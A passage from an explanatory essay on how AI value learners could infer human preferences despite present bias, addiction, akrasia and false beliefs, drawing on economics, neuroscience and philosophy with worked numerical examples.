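Strack and Taubinsky prove that for a choice between two options, only a reversal that happens every time rules out time consistency. The runner gets up on two mornings out of ten, so those two runs may have been worth a great deal and the other eight not worth the trouble. They also say that adding data on who accepts commitment contracts does not solve the problem, which counts against Abbring and colleagues' hopes for commitment devices.

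In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that an observer can identify time inconsistency if people can price each option in a currency whose value to them stays the same, which might be money in the distant future. The observer could ask the runner, in the evening and again in the morning, how much money a year from now would persuade them to skip the run. A time-consistent runner with accurate expectations would name an evening price equal to the average of their morning prices, whereas a present-biased runner's price would tend to drop overnight. Heidhues and Strack also find that prices help. If the observer knows what a sophisticated person would pay each day to have someone else complete the task at once, and δ is known, then twenty days of data determine b closely in their example, but five days do not.

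Even a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts may be unable to tell what they would do without present bias. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments, different utility functions can produce the same present-biased behavior yet imply different behavior for someone who discounts exponentially. Let b be 0.5, and suppose that getting up is worth −3 to a runner, who can then have coffee with a friend, worth 4, or go straight home, worth 0. In the moment, getting up for coffee is worth −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1. For a second runner, getting up is worth −1, coffee 0 and going straight home −4. Getting up for coffee is also worth −1 in the moment, and coffee still beats going home by 4, so the two runners behave identically. Without present bias, getting up for coffee would be worth 1 to the first runner and −1 to the second, so a helpful AI should wake only the first. The learner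 could use preparations the evening before to tell them apart only if it assumed that nobody enjoys preparing for its own sake.

When choices are this ambiguous, a learner has to rely on prior assumptions about how common present bias is, and the experimental results are mixed. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, found that at least half of his subjects were time consistent. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, a study of 697 low-income Chinese high school students, found a strong bias for both money and food, although several other recent studies had found none for money. A person's bias for money was only moderately correlated with their bias for food, so a learner should be cautious about applying an estimate of b from someone's financial choices to their food choices.

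### Whose values count

A learner that has overcome these difficulties and knows that the runner is present-biased still has to decide whether to serve the self who plans the run or the self who turns off the alarm. Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

One argument for favoring the planning self is that more of the runner's selves agree with it. The selves on all the earlier days want the Tuesday run to happen, and only the Tuesday self objects. Even that self wants to run on Wednesday and Thursday, so its objection seems to come from the date rather than from anything about running.

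There are also reasons to side with the acting self. It feels the cold, while the planner decides under a warm blanket the night before. Extra weight on the present might be a real preference, in which case the planner's relative indifference to present discomfort is no more authoritative. The acting self may also know more. If an AI held Strack and Taubinsky's time-consistent snackers to their healthy plans, they would lose 0.8 units per snack on average, because they could not use what they learn on the day. Enforcing the present-biased runner's plan would instead add 4 undiscounted units per morning. An AI that cannot tell these people apart does not know whether enforcing a plan would help.

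Evans and colleagues' learner infers undiscounted utilities, which match the planner's preference in the donut example. But with hyperbolic discounting, undiscounted utility can differ from what either self wants. If the benefits of exercise in the gym example were worth 22 instead of 30, the undiscounted total would be −1 − 16 + 22 = 5, which favors joining and exercising. The planner, who discounts the effort to a half and the benefits to a third, would value the plan at about −1.7 and stay away. A learner that recommended the gym would override the person's judgment at every moment, on the principle that all moments should count equally. Many people would accept that principle, but it is an ethical premise that the learner cannot infer from behavior.

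In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy grants that her framework may need an extension for people whose preferences change over time, but suggests that the conflict might resolve itself. She thinks superrationality may make a person's successive selves behave effectively as a single agent. Superrationality is the idea that agents who reason alike should treat their decisions as linked, since whatever convinces one will convince the others. In the morning, today's run alone is worth −1 to the runner. If the runner believes that getting up today also settles whether they get up tomorrow, tomorrow's run adds 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. The total becomes 1, so linking today to just one future morning is enough to get them up.

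This gives the acting self a reason to keep to the plan, which strengthens the planner's case. As a description of behavior, it fits people who live by rules such as "I always run on weekdays", but not someone who snoozes on eight mornings out of ten. If that person is present-biased, their selves are not yet acting as one agent, and a learner that assumes they are will mistake the snoozing for what the whole person wants.

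## Addiction: smokers who want to quit

A noise-based learner infers that a daily smoker values smoking. The standard economic theory of addiction largely supports that conclusion, but most smokers would not. In the United States in 2000, 70 percent of smokers said they wanted to quit completely, according to *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002). Trying to quit, 41 percent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 percent lasted more than three months.

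### Rational addiction

The standard theory comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that users look ahead and maximize their lifetime utility with stable preferences. Past use builds up a stock, which changes over time according to

change in the stock = current use − d × stock

where d is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. If a drug is harmful, a larger stock makes the user worse off overall but raises the value of another dose. A rational user knows this and counts the later harm as part of the price of each cigarette.

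Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. In a simplified version of their model, this happens when

(r + 2d) × A > H

Here A is how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of another dose, H is how quickly the harm accelerates as the stock grows, and r is the rate at which the person discounts the future. A high r makes the condition easier to meet, so people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

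A rational person could choose such a life, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose smoking is worth 4 and abstaining 0 to someone who did not smoke in the previous period. Someone who did smoke is hooked, and for them smoking is worth −1 and abstaining, with its withdrawal symptoms, −6. Being hooked is worse either way, but it increases the advantage of smoking over abstaining from 4 to 5. If each period counts 0.75 times as much as the one before, a hooked person who smokes forever gets −1/(1 − 0.75) = −4, which is better than the −6 from quitting for good. Starting to smoke is therefore worth 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1, which is better than the 0 from never smoking. Since this person makes no mistake by starting and never quitting, a learner would be right to infer that they want the addiction.

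The theory also explains some behavior that looks irrational. Becker and Murphy show that a rational user quits a strong addiction "cold turkey", and that a stressful event such as a divorce can set off a lasting addiction. A learner therefore can't treat a sudden change in someone's smoking as a sign of error.

### Announced price rises

Economists have tested the theory mainly by looking at prices. If smokers look ahead, news of a future price rise should make them smoke less even before it happens, because having smoked less will make it easier to cut down later. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found this pattern in 1994, using annual data on cigarette sales in American states. Another early test, *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990), found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than others.

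Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, considered the annual price data weak evidence. States had enacted only 8 of 160 tax increases at least a year in advance, so smokers could hardly have known what cigarettes would cost the following year. The result also changed sign when Gruber and Köszegi gave each state its own time trend.

They designed a better test using the gap between when a state enacts a tax increase and when it takes effect. They measured smoking by state and month from birth records, which cover about 4 million mothers a year. Mothers smoked less during the gap, by about 1.8 percent for a tax increase large enough to raise prices by 10 percent. Cigarette sales rose at the same time, apparently because people were stocking up. In California, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a tax increase of 25 cents.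 A learner that saw only purchases would have concluded that the announcement made people want to smoke more.

### A different smoker with the same behavior

The drop in smoking shows that these women did not ignore the future, but people who look ahead may still fail to carry out their plans. Gruber and Köszegi show this by adding beta-delta present bias to Becker and Murphy's model.

With the invented numbers above, suppose a second person is naively present-biased, with δ = 0.9 and b = 0.5. They fully expect to smoke once and quit in the next period, a plan worth 4 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 1.3, so they start. In the next period, quitting at once is worth −6, while smoking once more and then quitting is worth −1 − 2.7 = −3.7, so they put off quitting, as they do in every later period. Like the rational smoker, this person starts immediately and never stops, and each cigarette has the same utility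 for both of them. But starting makes the rational smoker better off by 1 and the second smoker, judged without the present bias, worse off by 5.

Gruber and Köszegi's present-biased smokers also cut down when they hear about a future price rise. The two models predict somewhat different responses depending on how far off a price change is, but the data were too imprecise to show which model was right. Gruber and Köszegi later argued in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002) that the available evidence fits time-inconsistent smokers at least as well as rational ones.

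The choice of model greatly affects policy. If smokers are rational, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi cite an estimate of 33 cents a pack for this harm, excluding second-hand smoke and low birth weight. In *Smoking Internalities*, Gruber explains that the figure is small partly because smokers who die early collect less Social Security. He adds that if smokers are rational, the best tax might be lower than the 1995 tax.

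If smokers are time inconsistent, the tax should also discourage what economists call internalities, the harm people do to their future selves. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life, because smokers die 6.1 years early on average. Even with mild present bias (b = 0.9 from one month to the next), they conclude that the tax should be at least about $1 a pack higher than harm to others would justify. The average tax at the time was 65 cents. With b = 0.9, smokers disregard a tenth of the $30.45, or about $3, but the correction can be smaller because the calculation assumes sophisticated smokers, who already hold back to restrain their later selves. Naive smokers would need a higher tax.

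Gruber and Köszegi admit they have not proved that smokers are time inconsistent, but they offer suggestive evidence from smokers' predictions about quitting. Among American high school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 72 percent of those who expected to be smoking five years later still were, compared with 74 percent of those who expected to have stopped, so the seniors look naive about their future smoking. Failed attempts to quit are more ambiguous, since a time-consistent smoker might try quitting to find out how hard it is. But the average smoker tries every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts fail within a week. Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that people learn so slowly.

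### Cue-triggered use

In both of these models, every cigarette is the best choice by the smoker's own standards when they light it. Bernheim and Rangel object that addicts sometimes describe their drug use as a mistake even while using. Their own model, which they developed further in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), has three premises: addicts often use by mistake, experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand and manage this weakness.

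The user switches between two modes. In the cold mode, they consider all the options and consequences, including the risk of losing control later. In the hot mode, they always take the drug, whatever they prefer. Past use makes the hot mode more likely because the brain has learned to associate more situations with the drug. Bernheim and Rangel explain the hot mode as a failure of attention, in which a cue makes the person think only about the high.

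Suppose that a woman who is trying to quit smokes on 60 of 100 evenings in a bar but on 5 of 100 at home. With β set to 1, a noise-based learner would give smoking an advantage of 0.41 in the bar and −2.94 at home, and infer that she enjoys smoking when she drinks. A learner with the cue-triggered model could infer that she never wants to smoke and that the bar puts her in the hot mode on 60 percent of evenings.

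To choose between these explanations, the learner needs data on where she was and what was around her each time she smoked or abstained, and on what she does about the cues when she is calm. If she liked smoking in bars, she would have no reason to walk home the long way to avoid them. Bernheim and Rangel cite many such precautions, including alcoholics taking disulfiram, a drug that makes them feel ill if they drink. They also mention that American soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after the war than other young male addicts, plausibly because they had left the cues behind.

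An economist could reply that bars make abstaining more unpleasant, and that the woman avoids them to spare herself the craving. In that case, smoking in the bar is not a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel's best answer is that recovering addicts are less likely to give in to a craving if someone reminds them of consequences they already know. A person who had properly weighed those consequences would learn nothing from the reminder. But the reminder might also work by spoiling the pleasure of the cigarette, so I don't think this evidence is decisive.

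In the cue-triggered model, a higher price can't deter someone in the hot mode, so a tax on those purchases takes the user's money without changing what they do. Bernheim and Rangel find that it is sometimes best to subsidize an addictive substance even though people use too much of it.

### Wanting and liking

Other researchers distinguish wanting a drug from enjoying it. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), the neuroscientist David Redish describes experiments in which Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson measured rats' facial expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine signals affected how strongly a reward reinforced their behavior, but not how much they appeared to enjoy it. Changing their opioid signals did affect their expressions of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson concluded that drugs acting on dopamine can make an animal want something more without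 liking it more.

Redish had earlier proposed a way for this to happen. In a common model of learning, the brain stores a value for each action and corrects it after each outcome:

new value = old value + η × (outcome − old value)

The learning rate η scales the correction, which falls to zero once the stored value matches the outcome. Dopamine seems to carry the correction signal, and Redish suggested that a drug adds to this signal chemically, so that the brain keeps registering an outcome better than expected. Suppose that a cigarette is really worth 1, that η is 0.5 and that the drug keeps the difference in brackets from falling below 0.2. After the stored value reaches 1, every further cigarette raises it by 0.1. After a hundred more cigarettes it is 11, though the smoker enjoys them no more than before.

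A noise-based learner would infer a utility close to 11 from this smoker's choices. To learn that the pleasure is 1, it would need a measure that does not depend on choice, such as ratings during use or the human equivalent of the rats' facial expressions. The evidence on tolerance that Bernheim and Rangel collect also suggests that choices can overstate pleasure, since many long-term users report weaker highs but keep using.

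Redish's formula is incomplete because it lets the value of the drug grow without limit. As Redish notes, even addicts buy less if the price rises far enough. People may also value things they do not enjoy, so showing that a smoker gets little pleasure from smoking does not by itself prove that smoking is a mistake.

### Persistent and resourceful users

Addiction is a particularly hard case for an agency-based learner because a dependent smoker may be extremely good at getting cigarettes. The goal of smoking takes very few words to describe, and few random policies would achieve it as well as the smoker does. Kosoy's ADAM measure could also give smoking a high score, just as it would give staying in bed a high score for a runner who needed ingenious excuses to do it.

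Redish warns against treating persistence as the mark of addiction. People admire the gymnast Kerri Strug for vaulting on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics, and Osip Mandelstam for continuing to write poetry after Stalin sent him to the gulag. An agency-based learner would give high scores to the vaulting, the poetry and the smoking, and the scores would not show that only the smoker might want to stop.

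The learner could do better if it considered the smoker's attempts to quit, but whether it does depends on which random policies it uses for comparison. Suppose a smoker makes three five-day attempts to quit in a year and smokes on the other 350 days. One candidate utility function gives a point for each day of smoking, and another gives a point for each stretch of at least five days without smoking.

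| Chance that a random policy smokes on a given day | Score for "values smoking" (bits) | Score for "values stretches without smoking" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,078 | 0 |
| 95 percent | 2 | 42 |

The first row compares the smoker with someone who rarely encounters cigarettes. Almost anyone like that would go five days without smoking several times a year, so the smoker's attempts to quit are not treated as evidence of wanting to quit. The second row compares the smoker with other dependent smokers who act at random. Among them, smoking is unremarkable and three stretches of five days without it are rare. The figures are invented and treat days as independent, although real cravings carry over from one day to the next, but the reversal does not depend on the exact numbers.

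The second comparison seems fairer to the smoker because it gives credit for resisting something hard to resist. But as with the runner's grogginess, somebody has to tell the learner that nicotine makes abstaining difficult.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Even a complete record of someone's drug use may not reveal what they think of it. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes two people who are addicted to the same drug and always give in to their craving. The unwilling addict also wants not to take the drug, and wants to act on that desire instead of the craving. The willing addict is happy with the craving, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Frankfurt calls desires about one's own desires second-order desires.

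A learner that inferred that an addict wants to be addicted would be right about the willing addict and wrong about the unwilling one. It could tell them apart by asking, or by observing what they do when someone offers a cure. The offer is an imperfect test, because an unwilling addict might turn it down out of fear or despair. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed.

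Addiction can also change the addict's attitudes. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong points out that addicts may say or show that they want to remain addicted, even though they would have wanted to avoid addiction if they had never started. Asking Frankfurt's willing addict now would therefore not settle whether the addiction was good for them.

Becker and Murphy's theory can explain this without assuming that the smoker makes any error. With the invented utilities from earlier and a discount factor of 0.82, starting to smoke is worth 4 − 0.82 × 5.56 = −0.56, so a rational person refuses the first cigarette. But if something like a divorce gets them hooked, smoking forever is worth −5.56 and quitting −6, so they keep smoking. One stable utility function accounts for both the earlier refusal and the later contentment. An AI that knew this function would keep the person away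 from cigarettes beforehand and leave them alone afterwards. This follows if the utilities and the discounting are right, though it may sound too convenient for cigarette companies.

Armstrong suggests that a value learner should treat something as a bias only if the person endorses that judgment at some level. This works well for the unwilling addict, who already disowns the craving. For the willing addict, the answer depends on whether the learner asks before or after the addiction began. Armstrong also gives the example of young people who do not want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. Few would say that growing old corrupts a person's values, so an earlier self's objection can't be enough to make a later preference spurious. A learner would need another reason to distrust the change, such as evidence that the drug bypassed the person's judgment.

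An AI that asks people which of their desires they endorse can influence the answers through its choice of questions. To avoid this, Armstrong proposes using data that the AI could not have influenced, such as people's behavior over the previous year, to infer what they wanted.

### A deposit that smokers lose if they smoke

One way to find out whether smokers want to quit is to see whether they will risk their own money on quitting. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish aids that make not smoking less unpleasant, such as nicotine patches, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. In one study they cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. A time-consistent smoker might well use a patch but would generally have no use for a self-control device, because they gain nothing by making an option they already reject worse.

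Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such a device with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. The bank then returned the money to customers who passed a urine test for nicotine and gave everyone else's to charity. Other smokers received cards with pictures of the damage smoking does, or only basic information about the dangers and quitting.

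Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11 percent) opened an account. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. About two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their money. After a year, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, whose pass rate was 9 to 15 percent, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted the people who did not take the test. The picture cards had no significant effect.

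The account probably helped some people, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only 21 account holders, 2.7 percent of everyone who received the offer, passed the surprise test. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, that is less than the smallest estimate of the effect, 3.4 points. The difference may be due to chance, since the margin of error is wide, or the offer may have encouraged some people who turned it down to quit. Two successful customers told interviewers they thought they would have quit eventually anyway. A third, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her free cigarettes, passed at six months but relapsed soon after the first year, much as Bernheim and Rangel's model would predict.

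Most of the 89 percent of smokers who turned down the account said that they wanted to stop at some point in their lives (72 percent, compared with 86 percent of those who accepted), so the low uptake doesn't show that they were content to smoke. Among smokers who want to quit, a time-consistent one doesn't need the account, a naive one doesn't expect to need it, and a sophisticated one might refuse because they expect to fail and lose the money. People may also distrust an unfamiliar product or find it inconvenient. When the bank did not send someone to collect the deposits, only 4 percent signed up.

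A learner could reasonably treat signing up as a sign that someone wants to quit, especially if the person also says so, but it should infer very little from a refusal. Even signing up can have another motive, as with one man who told interviewers that he had first done so to save for his wife's cancer medicine.

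## Akrasia: the dieter who acts against their own judgment

A dieter thinks a kale smoothie would be the better snack and could easily have one, but eats a donut instead. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting freely against one's own judgment, held at that moment, of what is best. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking it a mistake may be a different case, because a craving can make it hard to do otherwise.

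The usual definition comes from a 1970 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson. A person acts akratically if they do one thing intentionally, believe that they could do another, and judge that the other would be better, all things considered. Davidson seems to have assumed that the person is not compelled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. Philosophers still argue about where to draw the line between akrasia and compulsion. If there is no real line, the dieter is in much the same position as Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

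Akrasia differs from present bias because the person's judgment need not change. Unlike the runner, whose preference changes overnight, the dieter can judge kale to be better before, during and after eating the donut. Akrasia also doesn't have to favor the present. *Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) mentions Davidson's example of a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway. Extra weight on present comfort can't explain that, since it would have made him less likely to brush.

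### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but admits, without embarrassment, that he has never intended to. This man is akratic, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. For Holton, weakness of will is unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat. A dieter can be weak-willed without being akratic if the sight of a donut changes their mind about what is best.

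The word "unreasonably" is needed because some resolutions should be broken. Holton's example is someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Once the thirst becomes far worse than they expected, persisting would be stubborn.

A value learner would need different evidence for the two failings. Asking the dieter at the counter which snack is better could detect akrasia, but not a judgment that temptation has already changed. Comparing the choice with an earlier resolution could detect the change of mind, but it would miss the meat-eater, who never made a resolution. It might also count the thirsty person's glass of water as an error.

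### The view that people always do what they judge best

Some philosophers deny that akrasia happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts Socrates' claim in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who believes a better course is available will continue on their present one. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion from his theory of what it means to judge something better. Davidson partly agreed. In his account, as Tenenbaum explains, the akratic person judges one option better in light of all the reasons but also judges outright that the other is better, and the irrationality lies in the conflict between the two judgments. Many philosophers deny that the akratic person makes this outright judgment.

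The noise-based learner's formula is a statistical version of Socrates's view. If the dieter eats the donut on most days, the learner infers that the dieter values it more than kale. It then has to treat the dieter's claim that kale is better as insincere, as a report of what nutritionists recommend, or as a judgment that lapses whenever a donut is available. Any of these could be true of a particular dieter, but they are harder to believe of someone who says, while eating the donut with nobody to impress, that eating it is a mistake.

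Even if Socrates is right, the learner has a problem. If the dieter's judgment lapses for five minutes a day, the learner has to choose between the dieter's selves, as it did with the runner.

### A dieter with two reward functions

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models the dieter with two reward functions. System 1 stands for fast, automatic responses, and its rewards are 1 for the donut and 0 for kale. System 2 stands for slow deliberation, which takes the diet into account, and its rewards are −1 for the donut and 1 for kale. Resisting the donut takes self-control, and the model sets the cost at ψ times the system 1 reward that the dieter gives up. For a snack right now, this makes

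value of the donut = −1

value of kale = 1 − ψ

so the dieter eats kale only if ψ is at most 2.

If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, system 1 discounts the rewards by γ1, and system 2 discounts them less, by γ2. The donut is then worth −γ2 and kale γ2 − ψγ1, so the dieter commits to kale if ψ is at most 2γ2/γ1. With γ2 = 0.99 and γ1 = 0.6, the limit is 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. To an observer this looks the same as present bias, but the system 2 rewards favor kale on both days.

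Whether this dieter is akratic depends on what we count as their judgment. If their judgment includes only the system 2 rewards, eating the donut goes against it. If it also includes the effort of resisting, then with ψ = 3 the donut is worth −1 and kale −2, so the donut is the better choice overall.

An observer cannot tell from the dieter's choices alone how tempting a donut is or how hard it is to resist, because the choices depend only on the product of ψ and the system 1 rewards. A very tempting donut that is easy to resist produces the same behavior as a mildly tempting one that is hard to resist. Physical signs of effort might help. Holton cites evidence that people who make themselves act against their inclinations have raised blood pressure and pulse. But he also notes that choosing from a long and attractive menu can feel like a struggle, so effort alone would not prove that someone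 was resisting temptation.

### The donut and the kale on a grid

Peysakhovich then put the dieter on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, either of which ends the walk. The discount factors were again 0.99 and 0.6, and ψ, which sets how hard self-control is, was 5. At that value, the dieter would choose a donut for today or tomorrow and kale only for the day after that, when the limit on ψ reaches 2 × (0.99/0.6)², or about 5.4. On the grid, a dieter who starts close to the donut eats it, while one who starts from the far corner takes a detour around the donut and reaches the kale.

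Peysakhovich calls the two versions of the model naive and sophisticated. These names describe how the model calculates the cost of self-control, not whether the dieter foresees their own lapses. In the sophisticated version, the cost depends on the system 1 reward that the dieter's whole plan gives up. The naive version calculates the cost of each step as if the dieter would head straight for the donut afterward, so every step away from it has a cost. With these numbers, a step directly away from the donut has a cost of 3.2 when the donut is one step away and 0.25 when it is six steps away. The naive dieter therefore stays far from the donut, while the sophisticated one passes much closer.

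To test value learners, Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks of each kind from starting points across the grid, with very little noise, and gave the learners the true discount factors. A standard noise-based learner inferred that both kinds of dieter like donuts, because a rational person who is one move from the donut and ten from the kale will eat the donut only if it is worth at least 0.99⁹ (about 91 percent) as much as the kale. A designer who trusted this result would conclude that the dieter prefers a donut to nothing, and an assistant built on it might keep the kitchen stocked with donuts.

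A learner with the correct two-system model correctly inferred that only the system 1 reward for donuts is positive. The naive model made the same mistake as the standard learner when fitted to sophisticated dieters, but the sophisticated model still ranked the preferences correctly when fitted to naive dieters. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but considers the question open. Based on these results, a designer who doesn't know which version is true should assume the sophisticated one, since it ranked the preferences correctly for both kinds of dieter. However, the results come from a single grid with a single set of parameters, and Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human behavior will be entirely correct.

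Peysakhovich also gave the learner the two discount factors, which a real observer would not have. In the sophisticated version, the learner can separate the two reward functions only because these factors differ. If both were 0.99, the dieter would behave exactly like an ordinary person who values the donut at 4 and kale at 1. The model therefore identifies the dieter's judgment only as the more patient reward function. That works for most diets, but not for Davidson's man with the toothbrush, who judged it better to skip brushing.

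These dieters were all simulated, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its model has a single reward function but assumes that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. The model correctly predicted 65 percent of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 55 percent for a standard learner, and 72 percent of the drivers' actions, compared with 63 percent. The inferred rewards were consistent with the standard learner's, so a wrong assumption about planning distorted them less here than on Peysakhovich's grid. One likely reason is that the participants were playing for points and had no diet to break. The model also provides another possible explanation for the dieter's behavior, which is that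 they might stop thinking ahead near a donut. That would be a mistake but not akrasia, because the dieter would not judge kale to be better while eating the donut.

### What the dieter's behavior optimizes

Peysakhovich shows that the sophisticated dieter follows the policy that maximizes V2 + ψV1, where V1 and V2 are the discounted totals of each system's rewards. He did not test an agency-based learner, but his formula suggests that such a learner would infer this sum, because the dieter's behavior maximizes it. With ψ = 5, a donut eaten immediately is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and kale is worth 1. The learner would mistake a compromise between judgment and temptation for the dieter's values.

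The penalty for complexity might lead the learner to the right answer, because the sum takes longer to describe than "values kale". If most of the observed walks start far from the donut and end at the kale, the learner could choose that simpler description. But "values donuts" is just as short, and the learner could choose it instead if most of the walks start near the donut. The inferred value would then depend on where the observer happened to watch.

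The error becomes serious when an AI acts on it. Suppose both snacks are on the table and a friend takes the donut away before the dieter notices it. The dieter would have eaten the donut, worth −1 by their own judgment, but now eats kale, worth 1, without any struggle. Under the compromise, the friend has reduced the dieter's utility from 4 to 1, so an AI using it to help the dieter should bring the donut back. The compromise correctly predicts what the dieter chooses from the available options but gives the wrong value for removing one. An observer could discover this by watching whether the dieter asks people to keep donuts out of the house.

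### When the considered judgment is the mistake

Peysakhovich argues that two-system models have an advantage over hyperbolic discounting because they give a clear answer to whether an intervention helps someone. He acknowledges that the answer is clear only if system 2 holds the person's true values. That assumption is natural for donuts but can be badly wrong in other cases.

Arpaly's best-known counterexample comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery and believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. After thinking it over, he decides that he should turn Jim in, but he finds that he can't and blames his own weakness. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against your own best judgment. In her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself by spending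 time with him, although he never puts this into words. A learner that treated system 2's conclusions as a person's true values would infer that Huck wants Jim captured and that his loyalty is a failure of self-control, and an AI that served those values would help him find the slave hunters.

Philosophers disagree about what moves Huck. Jonathan Bennett thought it was sympathy without moral insight. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is akratic. When Twain revised the episode for public readings, he had Huck admit that he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong, so Huck may have had no settled judgment to act against at the crucial moment. If Holton is right, Huck would have told a learner that questioned him in the canoe that he was unsure, which is better than a confident wrong answer. But a learner that relied on the decision Huck had reached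 after thinking it over would still have betrayed Jim.

Huck's error is a moral one, but value learners are usually meant to infer more personal preferences. *Acting Rationally* (2019), a blog post, summarizes a personal example from Arpaly. Emily quits a doctoral program although her best judgment is that she should stay. Her dissatisfaction is a response to good reasons for leaving that she has never considered. The dieter could be in a similar position. Someone who is already dangerously thin may judge every meal to be a lapse, and an assistant that trusted system 2 would help them starve. Peysakhovich's reward numbers would fit this person's behavior just as well.

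Behavior should not always overrule judgment, because an AI would then treat every lapse from a diet as the dieter's true preference. Some researchers instead put conditions on the judgment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want AI systems to keep people's values both reflectively endorsed and "epistemically grounded". Huck's judgment meets the first condition but fails the second, because it rests on false beliefs about slavery. To apply the second condition, an AI needs its own view of which beliefs are false, including moral ones.

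Economists have a parallel dispute about reconstructing the preferences people would have if they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that no inner agent is necessary if rationality is a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together. Peysakhovich also says he does not mean his two systems literally. But consistency alone does not settle Huck's case, because he could make his attitudes consistent either by giving up his belief about stealing or by giving up Jim.

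A learner might do better to ask people what they care about as well as what they judge right. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly describes Ted, who believes that drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in crisis because it will help her to talk. Ted sincerely says that he wants his friends to be happy, which explains the drink far better than his views on alcohol. Asking Huck what he cared about would probably have helped too, because he knew that Jim was his friend. It would help less with a dieter who sincerely cares about both the diet and the donuts.

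## False beliefs: the walk to a closed noodle shop

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks petrol mixed with tonic, believing the petrol is gin. Williams thinks the man has no reason to drink it, although the man believes he has one and acts rationally relative to that belief. Unlike the dieter with the donut, he does what he judges best, but he is mistaken about what is in the bottle.

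Williams points out that we can describe the man's desire as a desire for gin or as a desire to drink what is in this bottle. The second desire exists only because of his false belief. A value learner has to choose between the same two descriptions. If it knows what the bottle contains and assumes that the man does too, it will treat his drink as evidence that he likes petrol, and an assistant built on it might order more. A learner that also infers beliefs can conclude that he likes gin. The man may not have been careless if the label said "gin" and he had no way of knowing better, but that doesn't mean he wants petrol.

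### The diner who passes a closed shop

Evans and colleagues studied a diner who takes a long route to the vegetarian cafe, avoiding a tempting donut store. They also considered a version in which the noodle shop along this route is closed and the diner may not know it. A learner that assumes the diner has full knowledge and no present bias has to explain the detour as noise or a liking for long walks. If the learner allows for false beliefs, it can infer that the diner may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

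For the learner built by Evans and colleagues, the inference about noodles depends on what the diner believed. The walk is best explained by the diner liking noodles a lot if they were confident that the shop was open, but it provides no evidence about noodles either way if they thought it was closed.

Evans and colleagues showed this walk to 40 people and asked them to explain it in their own words. Another 31 people explained the walk in which the diner heads toward the cafe but ends up at the farther of two donut stores. Nobody told either group what the diner liked or knew. Both groups gave explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences more often than ones based on temptation. One person wrote that the diner had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. In the donut case, people suggested that the diner didn't know about the nearer store or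 liked the farther one better. The learner and the human judges agreed on the three best explanations for each walk. Temptation did worse partly because it produces these walks only if the diner's utilities lie in a narrow range.

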